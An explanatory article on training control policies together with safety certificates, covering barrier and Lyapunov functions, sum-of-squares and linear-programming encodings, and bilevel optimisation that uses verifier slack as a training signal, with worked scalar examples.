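# Training a control policy through its safety certificate: bilevel optimisation and differentiable verification

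## Policies, certificates and the problem of verifying after training

A control policy is a rule that reads the state of a physical system and chooses what its actuators do next. A car's adaptive cruise control, for example, reads the speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead and sets the throttle. Engineers often obtain policies by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A high reward does not prove that the policy is safe, so where failure could hurt someone, engineers also want a safety certificate. This is a mathematical function whose existence proves that the system never enters a dangerous state under that policy.

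The usual approach is to train the policy first and then search for a certificate. The search can instead run inside the training, so that its result can guide each change to the policy. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, formulated this as two nested optimisation problems, with policy learning as the outer problem and the certificate search as the inner one.

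### Systems, policies and safety

Let x be the state of the system, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities, and let u be the control input. A differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), gives the rate at which the state changes. The policy is a function u = π(x; θ), where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. Substituting the policy into the equation gives the closed-loop system

dx/dt = f(x, π(x; θ)),

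which runs by itself. For reasonably smooth f and π, the starting state fixes the whole future trajectory, and a change in θ changes that future.

A safety requirement specifies a set of initial states X₀ and a set of unsafe states Xᵤ, both inside the state space X. The system has infinite-time safety if no trajectory that starts in X₀ enters Xᵤ at any time t ≥ 0. The lack of a time limit matters as much as the coverage of every initial state. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop in time. Its current state is safe, but no action can keep it safe. The policy made its mistake earlier, and a check that looks only one step ahead can miss it.

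Stability differs from safety in that it requires a system to stay near a target point or converge to it. A car that cruises down an empty lane forever is safe, although it never settles at a point. Convergence doesn't guarantee safety either, since a car can clip a wall and still come to rest in its parking space. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, distinguish the two properties because much earlier work obtained safety through stability, by confining the system to a region from which it converges. That is sufficient for safety, but it rules out many safe policies.

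The one-dimensional system dx/dt = x + u illustrates the definitions. Without control, its state moves away from zero. The policy u = −θx gives the closed loop dx/dt = (1 − θ)x, with solution x(t) = x(0)e^((1−θ)t). The state space is the interval from −3 to 3, the initial states are those with |x| ≤ 1, and the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 2. With θ = 0.5, a trajectory from x = 1 reaches the unsafe set after about 1.4 time units. The policy is safe exactly when θ ≥ 1.

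### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Few systems have a solution that anyone can write down. A barrier function proves safety without one. It is a function B(x) that meets three conditions for some fixed real number λ:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀;
- B(x) > 0 for every x in Xᵤ;
- dB/dt − λB(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X,

where dB/dt = (∂B/∂x) · f(x, π(x; θ)) is the rate at which B changes as the state moves. By the first two conditions, the zero level of B separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. The third prevents a crossing. This version of the condition comes from Kong, He and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*, and the proof takes a few lines. Follow B along a trajectory that starts in X₀, and multiply it by e^(−λt). The derivative of the product is e^(−λt)(dB/dt − λB), which the third condition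 makes zero or negative, so the product never rises above its starting value. Hence

B(x(t)) ≤ B(x(0)) e^(λt) ≤ 0 for all t ≥ 0.

Every unsafe state has B > 0, so the trajectory never meets one. (The argument needs the trajectory to remain in X, since the third condition holds only there.)

The proof works for any λ, but the choice affects which functions qualify. With λ = 0, B may never increase. With λ < 0, a negative B may rise towards zero provided that it slows down on the way, so Kong and colleagues recommend negative values as less conservative. Where B is positive, however, a negative λ is stricter than λ = 0, because B must fall. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) note in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that, under a closely related condition, a system that starts outside the safe region therefore converges towards it.

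In the one-dimensional example, we can use B(x) = x² − 2 as the certificate. It is at most −1 on the initial states and at least 2 on the unsafe ones, and dB/dt = 2(1 − θ)x². With λ = 0, the third condition holds exactly when θ ≥ 1, so this B certifies every safe policy in the family.

A Lyapunov function is the corresponding certificate for stability. It acts as a generalised energy V(x) that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increasing along the system's trajectories (dV/dt ≤ 0). These conditions prove that a system which starts near the target stays near it. Dawson and colleagues explain that convergence to the target requires the strict condition dV/dt < 0 at every other state. Wang and colleagues give the conditions as V ≥ 0 and dV/dt ≤ 0. A function that is zero everywhere satisfies both for any policy, so a certificate search must separately require V to be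 positive away from the target. In the example, V = x² gives dV/dt = 2(1 − θ)x², which proves convergence for θ > 1. At θ = 1 the state does not move, and V proves only that it does not drift away.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, also covers another type of certificate, contraction metrics, which extend the Lyapunov idea to systems that track a moving reference.

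### Linear programs, semidefinite programs and dual variables

Finding B by hand takes intuition and luck. To automate the search, engineers choose a form for B, typically a polynomial with unknown coefficients β, and use a solver to look for coefficients that meet the conditions. With the policy and λ fixed, each condition at each state x is a linear inequality in β. There are infinitely many states, but algebraic techniques such as sum-of-squares encoding can replace these inequalities with a finite linear or semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle.

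A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear function under linear equalities and inequalities. Van Roy and Mason, in *Duality*, use the example of a factory that makes x₁ thousand cars and x₂ thousand trucks and earns a profit of 3x₁ + 2.5x₂ million dollars. Four capacities limit production, and two of them, metal stamping (4x₁ + 2.86x₂ ≤ 100) and engine assembly (3x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 100), determine the most profitable plan. In both constraints, 100 is the full present capacity. The most profitable plan is to make about 20,400 cars and 6,500 trucks, which earns $77.3 million.

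Each constraint in such a problem has a dual variable, or shadow price, which is the rate at which the best profit rises as that constraint is loosened. One more percentage point of stamping capacity is worth about $0.681 million, and one of engine assembly about $0.092 million. Car assembly and truck assembly have capacity to spare, so their shadow prices are zero. The shadow prices solve a second linear program, called the dual. In the dual, a buyer wants to pay as little as possible for the factory's entire capacity, and the owner refuses any prices at which the capacity needed for one car or truck would sell for less than the profit on making it. The least the buyer can pay is again $77.3 million (100 × 0.681 + 100 × 0.092).

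These prices hold only for small changes. A large enough expansion of engine assembly would make truck assembly the bottleneck and alter the prices. Within that range, the prices can be used to calculate how a change in the constraints affects the optimum without solving the problem again. This is useful if the constraints come from a control policy and the change is an adjustment to θ.

A semidefinite program (SDP) also has a linear objective, but its constraint is that a symmetric matrix F(x) = F₀ + x₁F₁ + … + xₘFₘ has no negative eigenvalues. Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, show that every LP is an SDP whose matrix is diagonal. One of their examples minimises the largest eigenvalue of a matrix A(x) by minimising t subject to tI − A(x) having no negative eigenvalues. If A is a 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries x and −x and off-diagonal entries 1, the constraint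 becomes t ≥ √(1 + x²), and the optimum is t = 1 at x = 0. This feasible region has a curved boundary, which no finite list of linear inequalities in x and t can reproduce. SDPs are therefore more expressive than LPs, and solvers still handle them efficiently at moderate size. SDPs have dual variables too, but the theory is weaker because, without a regularity condition, the optimal values of the problem and its dual can differ.

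### Bilevel optimisation

The certificate search becomes an LP or SDP because the policy stays fixed. If a solver chose θ and β together, the third barrier condition would contain products of unknowns, and the problem would in general no longer be convex. Bilevel optimisation separates the two choices. The upper problem is solved for x, the lower problem is solved for the y that is optimal given x, and the upper objective depends on both. In *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, Pujara and Sinha (2025) compare this to a leader who must anticipate a follower's best response. Their example is a government that sets incentives to reduce fertiliser use, knowing that farmers will then maximise their own profit.

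A fertiliser levy gives a bilevel problem small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a farmer who uses y units of fertiliser at a levy of x per unit earns (4 − x)y − y²/2. The farmer's best choice is y = 4 − x. The government wants to minimise x² + y², where x² represents the burden of the levy and y² the pollution. If it anticipates the farmer's response, it minimises x² + (4 − x)² and sets x = 2, for a total of 8. If it treats y as fixed at its present value of 4, it sees no benefit in a levy and leaves x at zero, for a total of 16.

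In certified control, the training algorithm is the leader and chooses θ, and the verifier (the procedure that searches for a certificate) is the follower and chooses β. Zhu and Boedecker (2026) point out in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* that solving a bilevel problem exactly is NP-hard in general, and that the combined problem can be non-convex even when every function in it is convex. Practitioners settle for approximate solutions, and a common method in machine learning is to differentiate through the lower problem and follow the gradient.

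### Learn, then verify

The older approach avoids nested optimisation. It finishes training the policy, then uses a verifier to search for a certificate. If the verifier finds one, the certificate proves the policy safe for the system as modelled. A failed search can have several causes.

When verification fails, the policy may be unsafe, in which case no sound verifier could pass it. Or the policy may be safe while its certificate lies outside the family that the solver searched, because the polynomial degree was too low or the tractable conditions were stricter than the true ones. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) explain in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* that exact verification often takes too much computation, and the faster methods that replace it may be too loose to yield a proof. Better software will not remove the problem altogether, since,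 as Kresse and colleagues note, deciding exactly which states a system can reach is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

Both causes appear in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Their baseline was a reinforcement-learning method with a penalty-style safety constraint. They sought five certificates for its policies across four systems and found one. In one of the other cases, the policy was unsafe, so no certificate could exist. In the remaining three, they found no certificate among polynomials of degree up to six, and whether one existed remained unknown.

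Chaudhury and colleagues trained two policies for a simple wheeled vehicle, penalising loose bounds from a fast verifier more heavily in one than in the other. The vehicles moved in nearly identical ways, but the verifier's bounds on where they could go were much tighter for the policy with the heavier penalty. Whether a proof succeeds therefore depends partly on features of the policy that may not show in its behaviour and that ordinary training is not designed to improve.

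Verifying a policy only after training does not always fail. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained without a certificate in the loop passed the later check in only 20 per cent of runs in one control setting, but in every run in another. Adding a training loss that takes little compute, calculated on a grid of sample states, was enough for every run to pass in both settings, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting success to gradients through the certificate.

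When the check fails, a pass-or-fail result does not show the engineer which way to change the policy parameters θ. More reward training may move the policy in any direction, and Kresse and colleagues add that retraining changes it globally and can introduce new failures. Some verifiers return more information. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes loops that find states violating the condition and add them to the training data. Infeasible linear programs also provide more than a verdict. By Farkas' lemma, if no x ≥ 0 satisfies Ax = b, then some vector y satisfies Aᵀy ≥ 0 and bᵀy < 0. This vector is a numerical proof of the failure, but a routine that records only pass or fail discards it.

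### Limits on expected cost

Reinforcement learning can handle safety without a certificate by using a constrained Markov decision process, in which the training algorithm maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost of unsafe events at or below a threshold. This constraint is easy to include in training because the algorithm can estimate the expected cost from simulated runs, but it permits violations. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred complies. A lower threshold makes crashes rarer, but the constraint still applies to an average over starting states, and the algorithm can still check it only on a finite sample of runs.

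In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) set the stricter requirement that the state must stay in the safe set at every time step and from every initial state of interest. They observe that the predominant constrained methods, including some formulated with a similar requirement, generally offer no formal guarantee that the learned policy meets it. A barrier function provides this guarantee because its conditions hold over the whole state space, not just at sampled starting points.

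Yun and colleagues also report that synthesising and verifying explicit certificates scales poorly with the number of state variables and often produces overly cautious behaviour. A proof applies only to the model it uses. Wang and colleagues learn some of the system's physical parameters from data, so their certificates hold for the learned values, which may differ slightly from the true ones.

### What there is to differentiate

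Gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with θ. The derivative of a verifier's yes-or-no answer is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the answer flips. Training can instead differentiate a number that measures how far the check is from passing.

In the one-dimensional example, the largest violation of the third barrier condition is such a number. With B = x² − 2 and λ = 0 as before, and θ below 1, it occurs at the edge of the state space, where |x| = 3, and equals 18(1 − θ). The violation is 9 at θ = 0.5 and 7.2 at θ = 0.6. A pass-or-fail check rejects both policies without showing that the second is closer to passing. The violation's derivative with respect to θ is −18, so raising θ reduces it further. It reaches zero at θ = 1, the value at which the policy becomes safe.

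*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) applies the same idea to matrix conditions. The violation is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and the check passes when that eigenvalue is zero or negative. If the check fails, the designer can add the violation to the training loss as a penalty. Wang and colleagues go further by not fixing B in advance. Their verifier searches over the certificate's coefficients for the smallest relaxation, or slack, that makes the conditions feasible, and the training algorithm updates the policy using the derivative of that slack with respect to θ.

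## Turning a safety check into a linear or semidefinite program

The barrier conditions must hold at infinitely many states, too many to check one at a time, but a solver can try to prove them by finding an algebraic identity that makes each inequality obvious. For example, x² − 2x + 3 equals (x − 1)² + 2, so it is positive for every x. Checking the identity only requires comparing finitely many coefficients, because two polynomials are equal exactly when their coefficients are.

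The method requires the dynamics f, the policy π and the certificate B to be polynomials in the state x, and the sets to be described by polynomial inequalities. In the one-dimensional example, the inequality 1 − x² ≥ 0 describes the initial set.

### Sums of squares and Gram matrices

A polynomial p(x) is a sum of squares (SOS) if p = q₁² + … + qᵣ² for some polynomials q₁, …, qᵣ. It then cannot be negative anywhere. To search for the squares, list the monomials up to half the degree of p in a vector w(x), and look for a symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues such that

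p(x) = w(x)ᵀ Q w(x).

Q is the Gram matrix of p. If Q is positive semidefinite, it factors as LᵀL, so p is the squared length of the vector Lw(x), which is a sum of squares. Conversely, every sum of squares has a positive semidefinite Gram matrix.

For x² − 2x + 3, take w = (1, x). Multiplying out wᵀQw gives Q₁₁ + 2Q₁₂x + Q₂₂x², so Q₁₁ = 3, Q₁₂ = −1 and Q₂₂ = 1. Both eigenvalues of this matrix are positive. At higher degrees, the equations don't fully determine Q. With w = (1, x, x²), both x · x and 1 · x² contribute to the coefficient of x², and the solver can split that coefficient between them in any way that keeps the eigenvalues of Q nonnegative.

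The equations are linear in the entries of Q. If the coefficients of p depend linearly on unknowns β, they are linear in β and Q together. In both cases, the equations and the eigenvalue condition on Q form a semidefinite program.

### Multipliers for the sets

A barrier function has to be at most zero only on the initial states. Requiring −B to be SOS would force B ≤ 0 everywhere, including on the unsafe states, where B must be positive. Multipliers confine each requirement to its own set. Let the inequalities ξᵢ(x) ≥ 0 define X₀, ζᵢ(x) ≥ 0 define Xᵤ, and ψᵢ(x) ≥ 0 define X. The solver then looks for a B and SOS polynomials σᵢ, with a separate set of multipliers in each line, such that all three of these expressions are SOS:

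- −B − Σ σᵢξᵢ (initial states);
- B − ε − Σ σᵢζᵢ (unsafe states);
- −(∂B/∂x) · f(x, π(x; θ)) + λB − Σ σᵢψᵢ (rate of change).

On X₀, every ξᵢ is at least zero, so −B is at least a sum of nonnegative terms, and therefore B ≤ 0. Outside X₀, some ξᵢ is negative, and the first expression no longer determines the sign of B. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) includes a small constant ε > 0 that makes B strictly positive on the unsafe states. Wang and colleagues print their conditions without it. Read literally, those conditions hold for any policy when B and all the multipliers are zero, so satisfying them does not prove that a policy is safe.

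To build the program, an engineer goes through the following steps:

1. Choose a degree for B, degrees for the multipliers, and a value for λ.
2. Write each multiplier, and each of the three expressions, as wᵀQw with its own Gram matrix.
3. Match the coefficient of every monomial on the two sides.
4. Give the solver the linear equations and the condition that no Gram matrix has a negative eigenvalue.

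The unknowns are β, the coefficients of B, and the entries of the Gram matrices, whose size grows quickly with the degree and the number of state variables. The policy parameters θ appear only as numbers in the equations for the rate of change.

Any solution is a proof, and Putinar's Positivstellensatz gives conditions under which one exists. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem as follows. If a polynomial is strictly positive on a compact set, and the inequalities defining the set meet a technical condition called the Archimedean property, then the polynomial equals an SOS polynomial plus SOS multiples of those inequalities. The Archimedean property requires that, for some number N, the polynomial N − Σxᵢ² can be written in the same form. For a bounded state space, an engineer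 can ensure this by adding a redundant inequality that places the set inside a large ball.

The theorem does not limit the degree of the multipliers, but the degree must be fixed before a solver can run. *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets* (Heijmans-Kuryatnikova, Vera and Zuluaga, 2026) gives the best bound so far on the degree that suffices. The bound depends on the ratio between the polynomial's largest absolute value on a surrounding box and its smallest value on the set. Under common regularity assumptions it grows as the square of this ratio, compared with the tenth power in the best earlier result. This is a worst-case bound, and many problems need a far lower degree. Still, it suggests that a condition that holds by a small margin may need multipliers of high degree, so certifying a policy that is only just safe can take a lot of computation.

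### The scalar example worked through

Take the system dx/dt = (1 − θ)x again, with initial set x² ≤ 1, unsafe set x² ≥ 4 and B = x² − 2, but now with λ = −1. A multiplier of 1 settles the conditions on the initial and unsafe states:

−B − 1 · (1 − x²) = 1 and B − 1 · (x² − 4) = 2.

Both results are positive constants, which are sums of squares, and the second leaves room for ε. For the rate of change, without any multiplier, the expression is

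−dB/dt − B = 2(θ − 1)x² − (x² − 2) = (2θ − 3)x² + 2.

With w = (1, x), its Gram matrix is diagonal, with entries 2 and 2θ − 3. The check therefore passes exactly when θ ≥ 1.5, although every policy with θ ≥ 1 is safe.

Part of the shortfall arises because this version demands the inequality on the whole real line. Restricting it to the state space |x| ≤ 3 means subtracting σ(9 − x²), where σ ≥ 0 is a constant multiplier. This leaves

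(2θ − 3 + σ)x² + (2 − 9σ).

The constant term allows σ to be at most 2/9, and at that value the check passes for θ ≥ 25/18, or about 1.39. No other multiplier does better for this B and λ, because at |x| = 3 the original expression equals 9(2θ − 3) + 2, which is negative for any smaller θ. The SOS step therefore rejects no θ that satisfies the original condition, and the remaining rejections come from the choice of B and λ.

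A solver that is free to choose B does somewhat better. The best quadratic is x² − b with b just under 4, which certifies every θ above 23/18, or about 1.28. Raising the degree helps more. With B = x⁴ − 2, the rate-of-change expression is (4θ − 5)x⁴ + 2, which is SOS for θ ≥ 1.25 without any restriction on x. More generally, x²ᵐ − 2 certifies θ ≥ 1 + 1/(2m), so every θ above 1 passes at some degree. No degree is enough at θ = 1, because the state does not move, so dB/dt is zero and the condition with λ = −1 would require B ≤ 0 everywhere, including on the unsafe states.

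Changing λ requires no extra computation and helps more than all of the above. For B = x² − 2 on the whole line and λ ≤ 0, the check requires θ ≥ 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0, the rate-of-change expression becomes 2(θ − 1)x², which is SOS for every θ ≥ 1, so the check accepts every safe policy. With a positive λ, the check rejects them all, because the expression equals −2λ at x = 0.

The negative values of λ that Kong and colleagues prefer do not help in this example, because the condition binds where B is positive. The solver cannot choose λ, since λ multiplies the unknown coefficients of B, so in practice an engineer has to try several values.

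### Where sums of squares fall short

In one variable, every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares, which is why the scalar example shows no loss at that step. With more variables the two classes separate. The standard counterexample is the Motzkin polynomial,

x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But it can't be written as a sum of squares of polynomials. If a barrier condition required this polynomial to be nonnegative on the whole plane, a sum-of-squares solver would report failure even though the condition holds.

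Multipliers do not close the gap completely either. Ben Sassi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2014) prove in *Linear Relaxations of Polynomial Positivity for Polynomial Lyapunov Function Synthesis* that xy has no Putinar representation of any degree on the unit square 0 ≤ x, y ≤ 1, even though it is nonnegative there. Putinar's theorem covers only strictly positive polynomials, and xy is zero on two edges of the square. Adding any positive constant to xy guarantees a representation, though its degree may be high.

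### The linear-programming version

The polynomial xy is the product of two of the inequalities that define the square, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. A Handelman representation uses such products directly. It writes a polynomial as

p(x) = Σ cₐ g₁(x)^a₁ ⋯ gₘ(x)^aₘ, with every cₐ ≥ 0,

where gⱼ(x) ≥ 0 are the inequalities of the set. Every product is nonnegative on the set, so p is too. To find the numbers cₐ, an engineer fixes a maximum degree, lists all the products up to it, and matches coefficients as before. The unknowns are now plain nonnegative numbers instead of matrices, and the result is a linear program. For a barrier function, the polynomials to represent are −B on X₀, B − ε on Xᵤ and −dB/dt + λB on X. (Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of B in their LP, so that it is positive on the initial states.)

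Handelman's theorem guarantees a representation for any polynomial that is strictly positive on a compact polyhedron, a bounded set with flat faces. Wang and colleagues state it for every compact set defined by polynomial inequalities, which is too general. For the unit disc, defined by the single inequality 1 − x² − y² ≥ 0, the available products are powers of 1 − x² − y². These depend only on the distance from the centre, so no combination of them can equal x + 2, although x + 2 is positive on the disc. Their certificates are still sound, because any representation the solver finds is a proof, but the theorem does not guarantee that one exists for curved sets, including the discs and balls in their experiments. Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues give a version that covers curved sets by adding the inequalities of a surrounding box. With 1 + x ≥ 0 available, x + 2 can be written as 1 +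 (1 + x).

The scalar example shows how much an LP and an SDP can differ for the same certificate. It again uses B = x² − 2 and λ = −1, with the state space described by 3 − x ≥ 0 and 3 + x ≥ 0. Products of degree at most two can represent (2θ − 3)x² + 2 only when the coefficient of x² lies between −2/9 and 2/9, so the LP accepts θ from 1.39 to about 1.61 and rejects any larger θ. A policy with θ = 2 pushes the state towards zero harder and is safer by any ordinary standard, but the LP accepts it only once products up to degree five are allowed.

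With λ = 0, the LP accepts only θ = 1, whereas the SDP accepted every safe policy. The expression 2(θ − 1)x² is zero at x = 0, but every product of 3 − x and 3 + x is strictly positive there, so all the coefficients cₐ must be zero, which forces θ = 1. Ben Sassi and colleagues use this argument to show that x² has no Handelman representation on the interval from −1 to 1. Changing B doesn't help, because dB/dt is always zero at a point where the system is at rest. Lyapunov functions have the same problem, since they are zero at the target by definition.

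One repair is to split the state space at the resting point. On the interval from 0 to 3, x² is the product of x ≥ 0 with itself, and the LP again accepts every θ ≥ 1. The other repair, due to Ben Sassi and colleagues, adds constraints on the products to the LP. They rescale the domain to a unit box and use Bernstein polynomials, which are products of this kind with fixed weights. The LP replaces each Bernstein polynomial with a new variable and minimises p, which is linear in those variables, subject to known relations among them. For x² + y² on the square from −1 to 1, whose true minimum is 0, requiring only that the variables be nonnegative and add up to one gives a lower bound of −2. Limiting each variable to the maximum of its Bernstein polynomial raises the bound to −0.5, and adding the relations between polynomials of different degrees raises it to 0. When the coefficients of p are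 unknown, Farkas' lemma turns the requirement back into linear constraints.

The sources disagree on whether LPs or SDPs work better in practice. Ben Sassi and colleagues found Lyapunov functions for more of their benchmark systems with their LPs than with an SOS package, and with fewer numerical problems. Their LPs had the extra Bernstein relations and rectangular domains, so this result is weak evidence about the plain Handelman form on a ball. They also point out that LP solvers can work in exact arithmetic, whereas SDP solvers return approximate answers. *A bounded degree SOS hierarchy for polynomial optimization* (2015) describes LPs built from products of constraints as numerically ill-conditioned and the SDPs as better behaved in theory. In the lane-keeping task of Wang and colleagues, the SDP found a barrier function of degree four, while the LP needed degree six.

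### Sines, cosines and other functions

Many mechanical systems contain angles, and sin φ is not a polynomial. The usual remedy adds variables. For a pendulum with angle φ and angular velocity ω, let s = sin φ and c = cos φ. By the chain rule,

ds/dt = cω and dc/dt = −sω,

so the enlarged system in φ, ω, s and c has polynomial dynamics. Wang and colleagues handle their pendulum this way. The change involves no approximation, provided that the new variables start at consistent values.

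Chaubey and colleagues add the equation c² + s² − 1 = 0 to the description of the set so that the solver does not have to prove safety for pairs (s, c) that no angle produces. The equation also gets a multiplier, which may take either sign because it multiplies zero. For other functions, the available polynomial relations are looser. If y = eˣ, the relation is y ≥ 0, which allows many pairs (x, y) that never occur. The proof remains valid, but the check is stricter than necessary.

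The main alternative replaces the sine with a different polynomial on each piece of the angle's range and requires the certificate to hold for every approximation error within a proven bound. Chaubey and colleagues compared the two approaches on a turning vehicle and a planar multirotor. When they searched for a barrier and a policy together, adding variables let them certify a larger region with less computation than the finest set of pieces they tried. The piecewise approach also needs a constraint to keep the barrier function consistent where an angle wraps round. Without one, the barrier function for the turning vehicle had opposite signs at −π and π in 38.66 per cent of 10,000 test pairs, although each pair was one physical state.

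Added variables can also describe some neural-network policies exactly. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) encodes the common activation function y = max(0, z) as the constraints y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0.

### Searching for the policy and the certificate together

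For fixed θ and λ, the set of valid certificates is convex. Kong and colleagues verify that any weighted average of two barrier functions satisfies the same conditions. Convexity lets a solver determine, up to numerical accuracy, whether a certificate of the chosen form exists.

The problem is no longer convex when θ is also unknown. If B = β₂x² + β₀, then dB/dt = 2β₂(1 − θ)x², which contains the product of β₂ and θ. Convex solvers rely on the midpoint between two valid solutions also being valid, and here it may not be. For example, on |x| ≤ 3 with λ = −1, the function x² − 3.6 certifies the policy θ = 1.3, and 10x² − 10 certifies θ = 1.45. The midpoint of these two pairs is the function 5.5x² − 6.8 with the policy θ = 1.375. At |x| = 3, its rate-of-change expression is about −5.6, so the certificate fails.

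The classical remedy is to alternate. With the policy fixed, the search for B is convex, and with B fixed, so is the search for a policy whose parameters enter the dynamics linearly. Chaubey and colleagues give a recent version for systems in which the control input enters linearly. They replace the constant λ by an unknown polynomial, and they also require the policy to respect limits on the input, so their conditions contain three kinds of product: B times λ, B times the multipliers for the input limits, and the gradient of B times the policy. Starting from an initial policy and multipliers, their algorithm

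1. holds the policy and the multipliers fixed and solves for B;
2. holds B fixed and solves for a new policy and new multipliers;
3. repeats, with an added constraint that every state certified so far stays certified.

If the first search for B is infeasible, the algorithm returns nothing. If either program is infeasible in a later round, it returns the certificate from the last complete round.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on a good starting point. In the scalar example, θ = 1.2 is a safe policy, but no quadratic certifies it with λ = −1, so the alternation cannot begin. *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (2018) avoids this by starting from a Lyapunov function that the engineer already has. *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2022) allows an arbitrary first candidate and presents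 the alternation as a heuristic.

Even from a valid start, the search can stall. Suppose an engineer wants the smallest θ that passes the check and begins with θ = 1.5 and B = x² − 2, again with |x| ≤ 3 and λ = −1. With B fixed, the engineer can lower θ to 1.39. If the engineer then fixes θ and searches for a valid certificate, the result may be x² − 2 again, because it is still valid. θ then cannot fall any further, although x² − 3.9 would have allowed it to reach about 1.28. Published algorithms therefore give the certificate step its own objective. For example, the algorithm in *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (2022) can raise the barrier's lowest value over a list of states that the engineer wants to certify. Such an objective makes stalling less likely but does not rule it out. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control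 Design* (2018) warns that alternation can become trapped at a local optimum that is still infeasible.

*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) describes a method for bilinear systems, whose equations are linear except for products of state and input. If the policy is a suitable ratio of polynomials, the search for a stabilising policy and its certificate becomes a single convex SOS program.

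A feasible start is harder to find in reinforcement learning, because a policy early in training usually has no certificate. The program is then infeasible, and the alternation has no solution to start from. Wang and colleagues observe that the constrained problem is often infeasible in this setting.

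## Coupling the verifier to the learner: slack, margin and normalisation

Unlike the alternating search, Wang and colleagues' method can start from a policy that has no certificate, because its training algorithm uses the slack as a loss to minimise.

### The two-level problem

The method starts with the problem of maximising J(θ, α) subject to the certificate conditions having a solution β. J is the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, averaged over starting states in X₀. The vector α holds physical parameters that the engineer knows only to within an interval. In the pendulum example, α is the gravitational acceleration, which lies between 9 and 10.5. After the LP or SDP encoding, the certificate conditions consist of inequalities Iᵢ(θ, α, β) ≥ 0 and equations Eⱼ(θ, α, β) = 0.

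The bilevel version has an outer problem,

maximise J(θ, α) − ρ c*(θ, α)² − ‖α − α₀‖² over θ and α,

and an inner problem that defines c*:

minimise c over β and c, subject to Iᵢ + c ≥ 0, −c ≤ Eⱼ ≤ c and c ≥ 0.

The penalty weight ρ, which Wang and colleagues write as λ, sets how much return the learner should give up to reduce the slack. The algorithm cannot compute the last term of the outer objective because the vector of true physical parameters, α₀, is unknown, so it fits α to the observed motion instead. It does not adjust α to improve the other two terms, which would let it raise the return or lower the slack by assuming more convenient parameter values.

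The inner problem has a solution for every policy, including unsafe ones, because a large enough c satisfies all the relaxed conditions. When c* is zero, the original conditions hold and β is a certificate, provided the conditions exclude trivial solutions such as B = 0.

### What the slack measures

In the SDP version, the Gram matrices must still be positive semidefinite, and the slack relaxes only the equations that match coefficients. For each monomial, the coefficient in the certificate expression may differ by at most c from the one the Gram matrix produces. The LP version relaxes its coefficient equations in the same way and keeps the weights on its products nonnegative. The same c applies to every monomial in all three barrier conditions, so the slack c* is the largest mismatch among them, and its derivative depends only on the coefficients whose mismatch is that large.

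In the scalar example with B = x² − 2 and λ = 0, the rate-of-change expression is 2(θ − 1)x². A Gram matrix can produce only a nonnegative coefficient for x². For θ below 1, the closest it can come to 2(θ − 1) is zero, so c* = 2(1 − θ). The largest violation on the interval from −3 to 3 is 18(1 − θ), nine times c*, because x² reaches 9 at the endpoints.

When a solver returns a tiny positive number where the exact answer is zero, it matters whether that number is a coefficient error or a violation at a state. In one test system of Wang and colleagues, both state variables run from −100 to 100, and with a quadratic barrier function the rate-of-change expression has degree four. An error of one millionth in the coefficient of x₁⁴ changes that expression by 100 at x₁ = 100. Rescaling the state so that every variable lies between −1 and 1 avoids most of this problem, because no monomial then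 exceeds 1 in absolute value.

### The training loop

The policy in their algorithm is a polynomial, θ · w(x), with a fixed list of monomials w(x) and trainable coefficients θ. The engineer also supplies the form of the certificate, the intervals for α and a shielding set. This set contains the states from which the system might enter the unsafe set at the next time step for some α in its interval. After converting sines and similar terms to polynomials, the algorithm starts from θ = 0 and repeats these steps:

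1. Run the current policy and record the trajectory, stopping early if the state enters the shielding set.
2. Update the estimate of α from the recorded motion.
3. Work backwards along the trajectory to compute the gradient of the return, J_θ.
4. Solve the LP or SDP for c* and β, and compute the derivative c*_θ.
5. Change the policy by θ ← θ + l(J_θ − 2ρc*c*_θ), where l is the step length, and increase ρ.
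6. Stop if c* = 0. Otherwise return to step 1.

Shielding protects the system only while it learns. The guarantee from the final barrier function does not depend on it.

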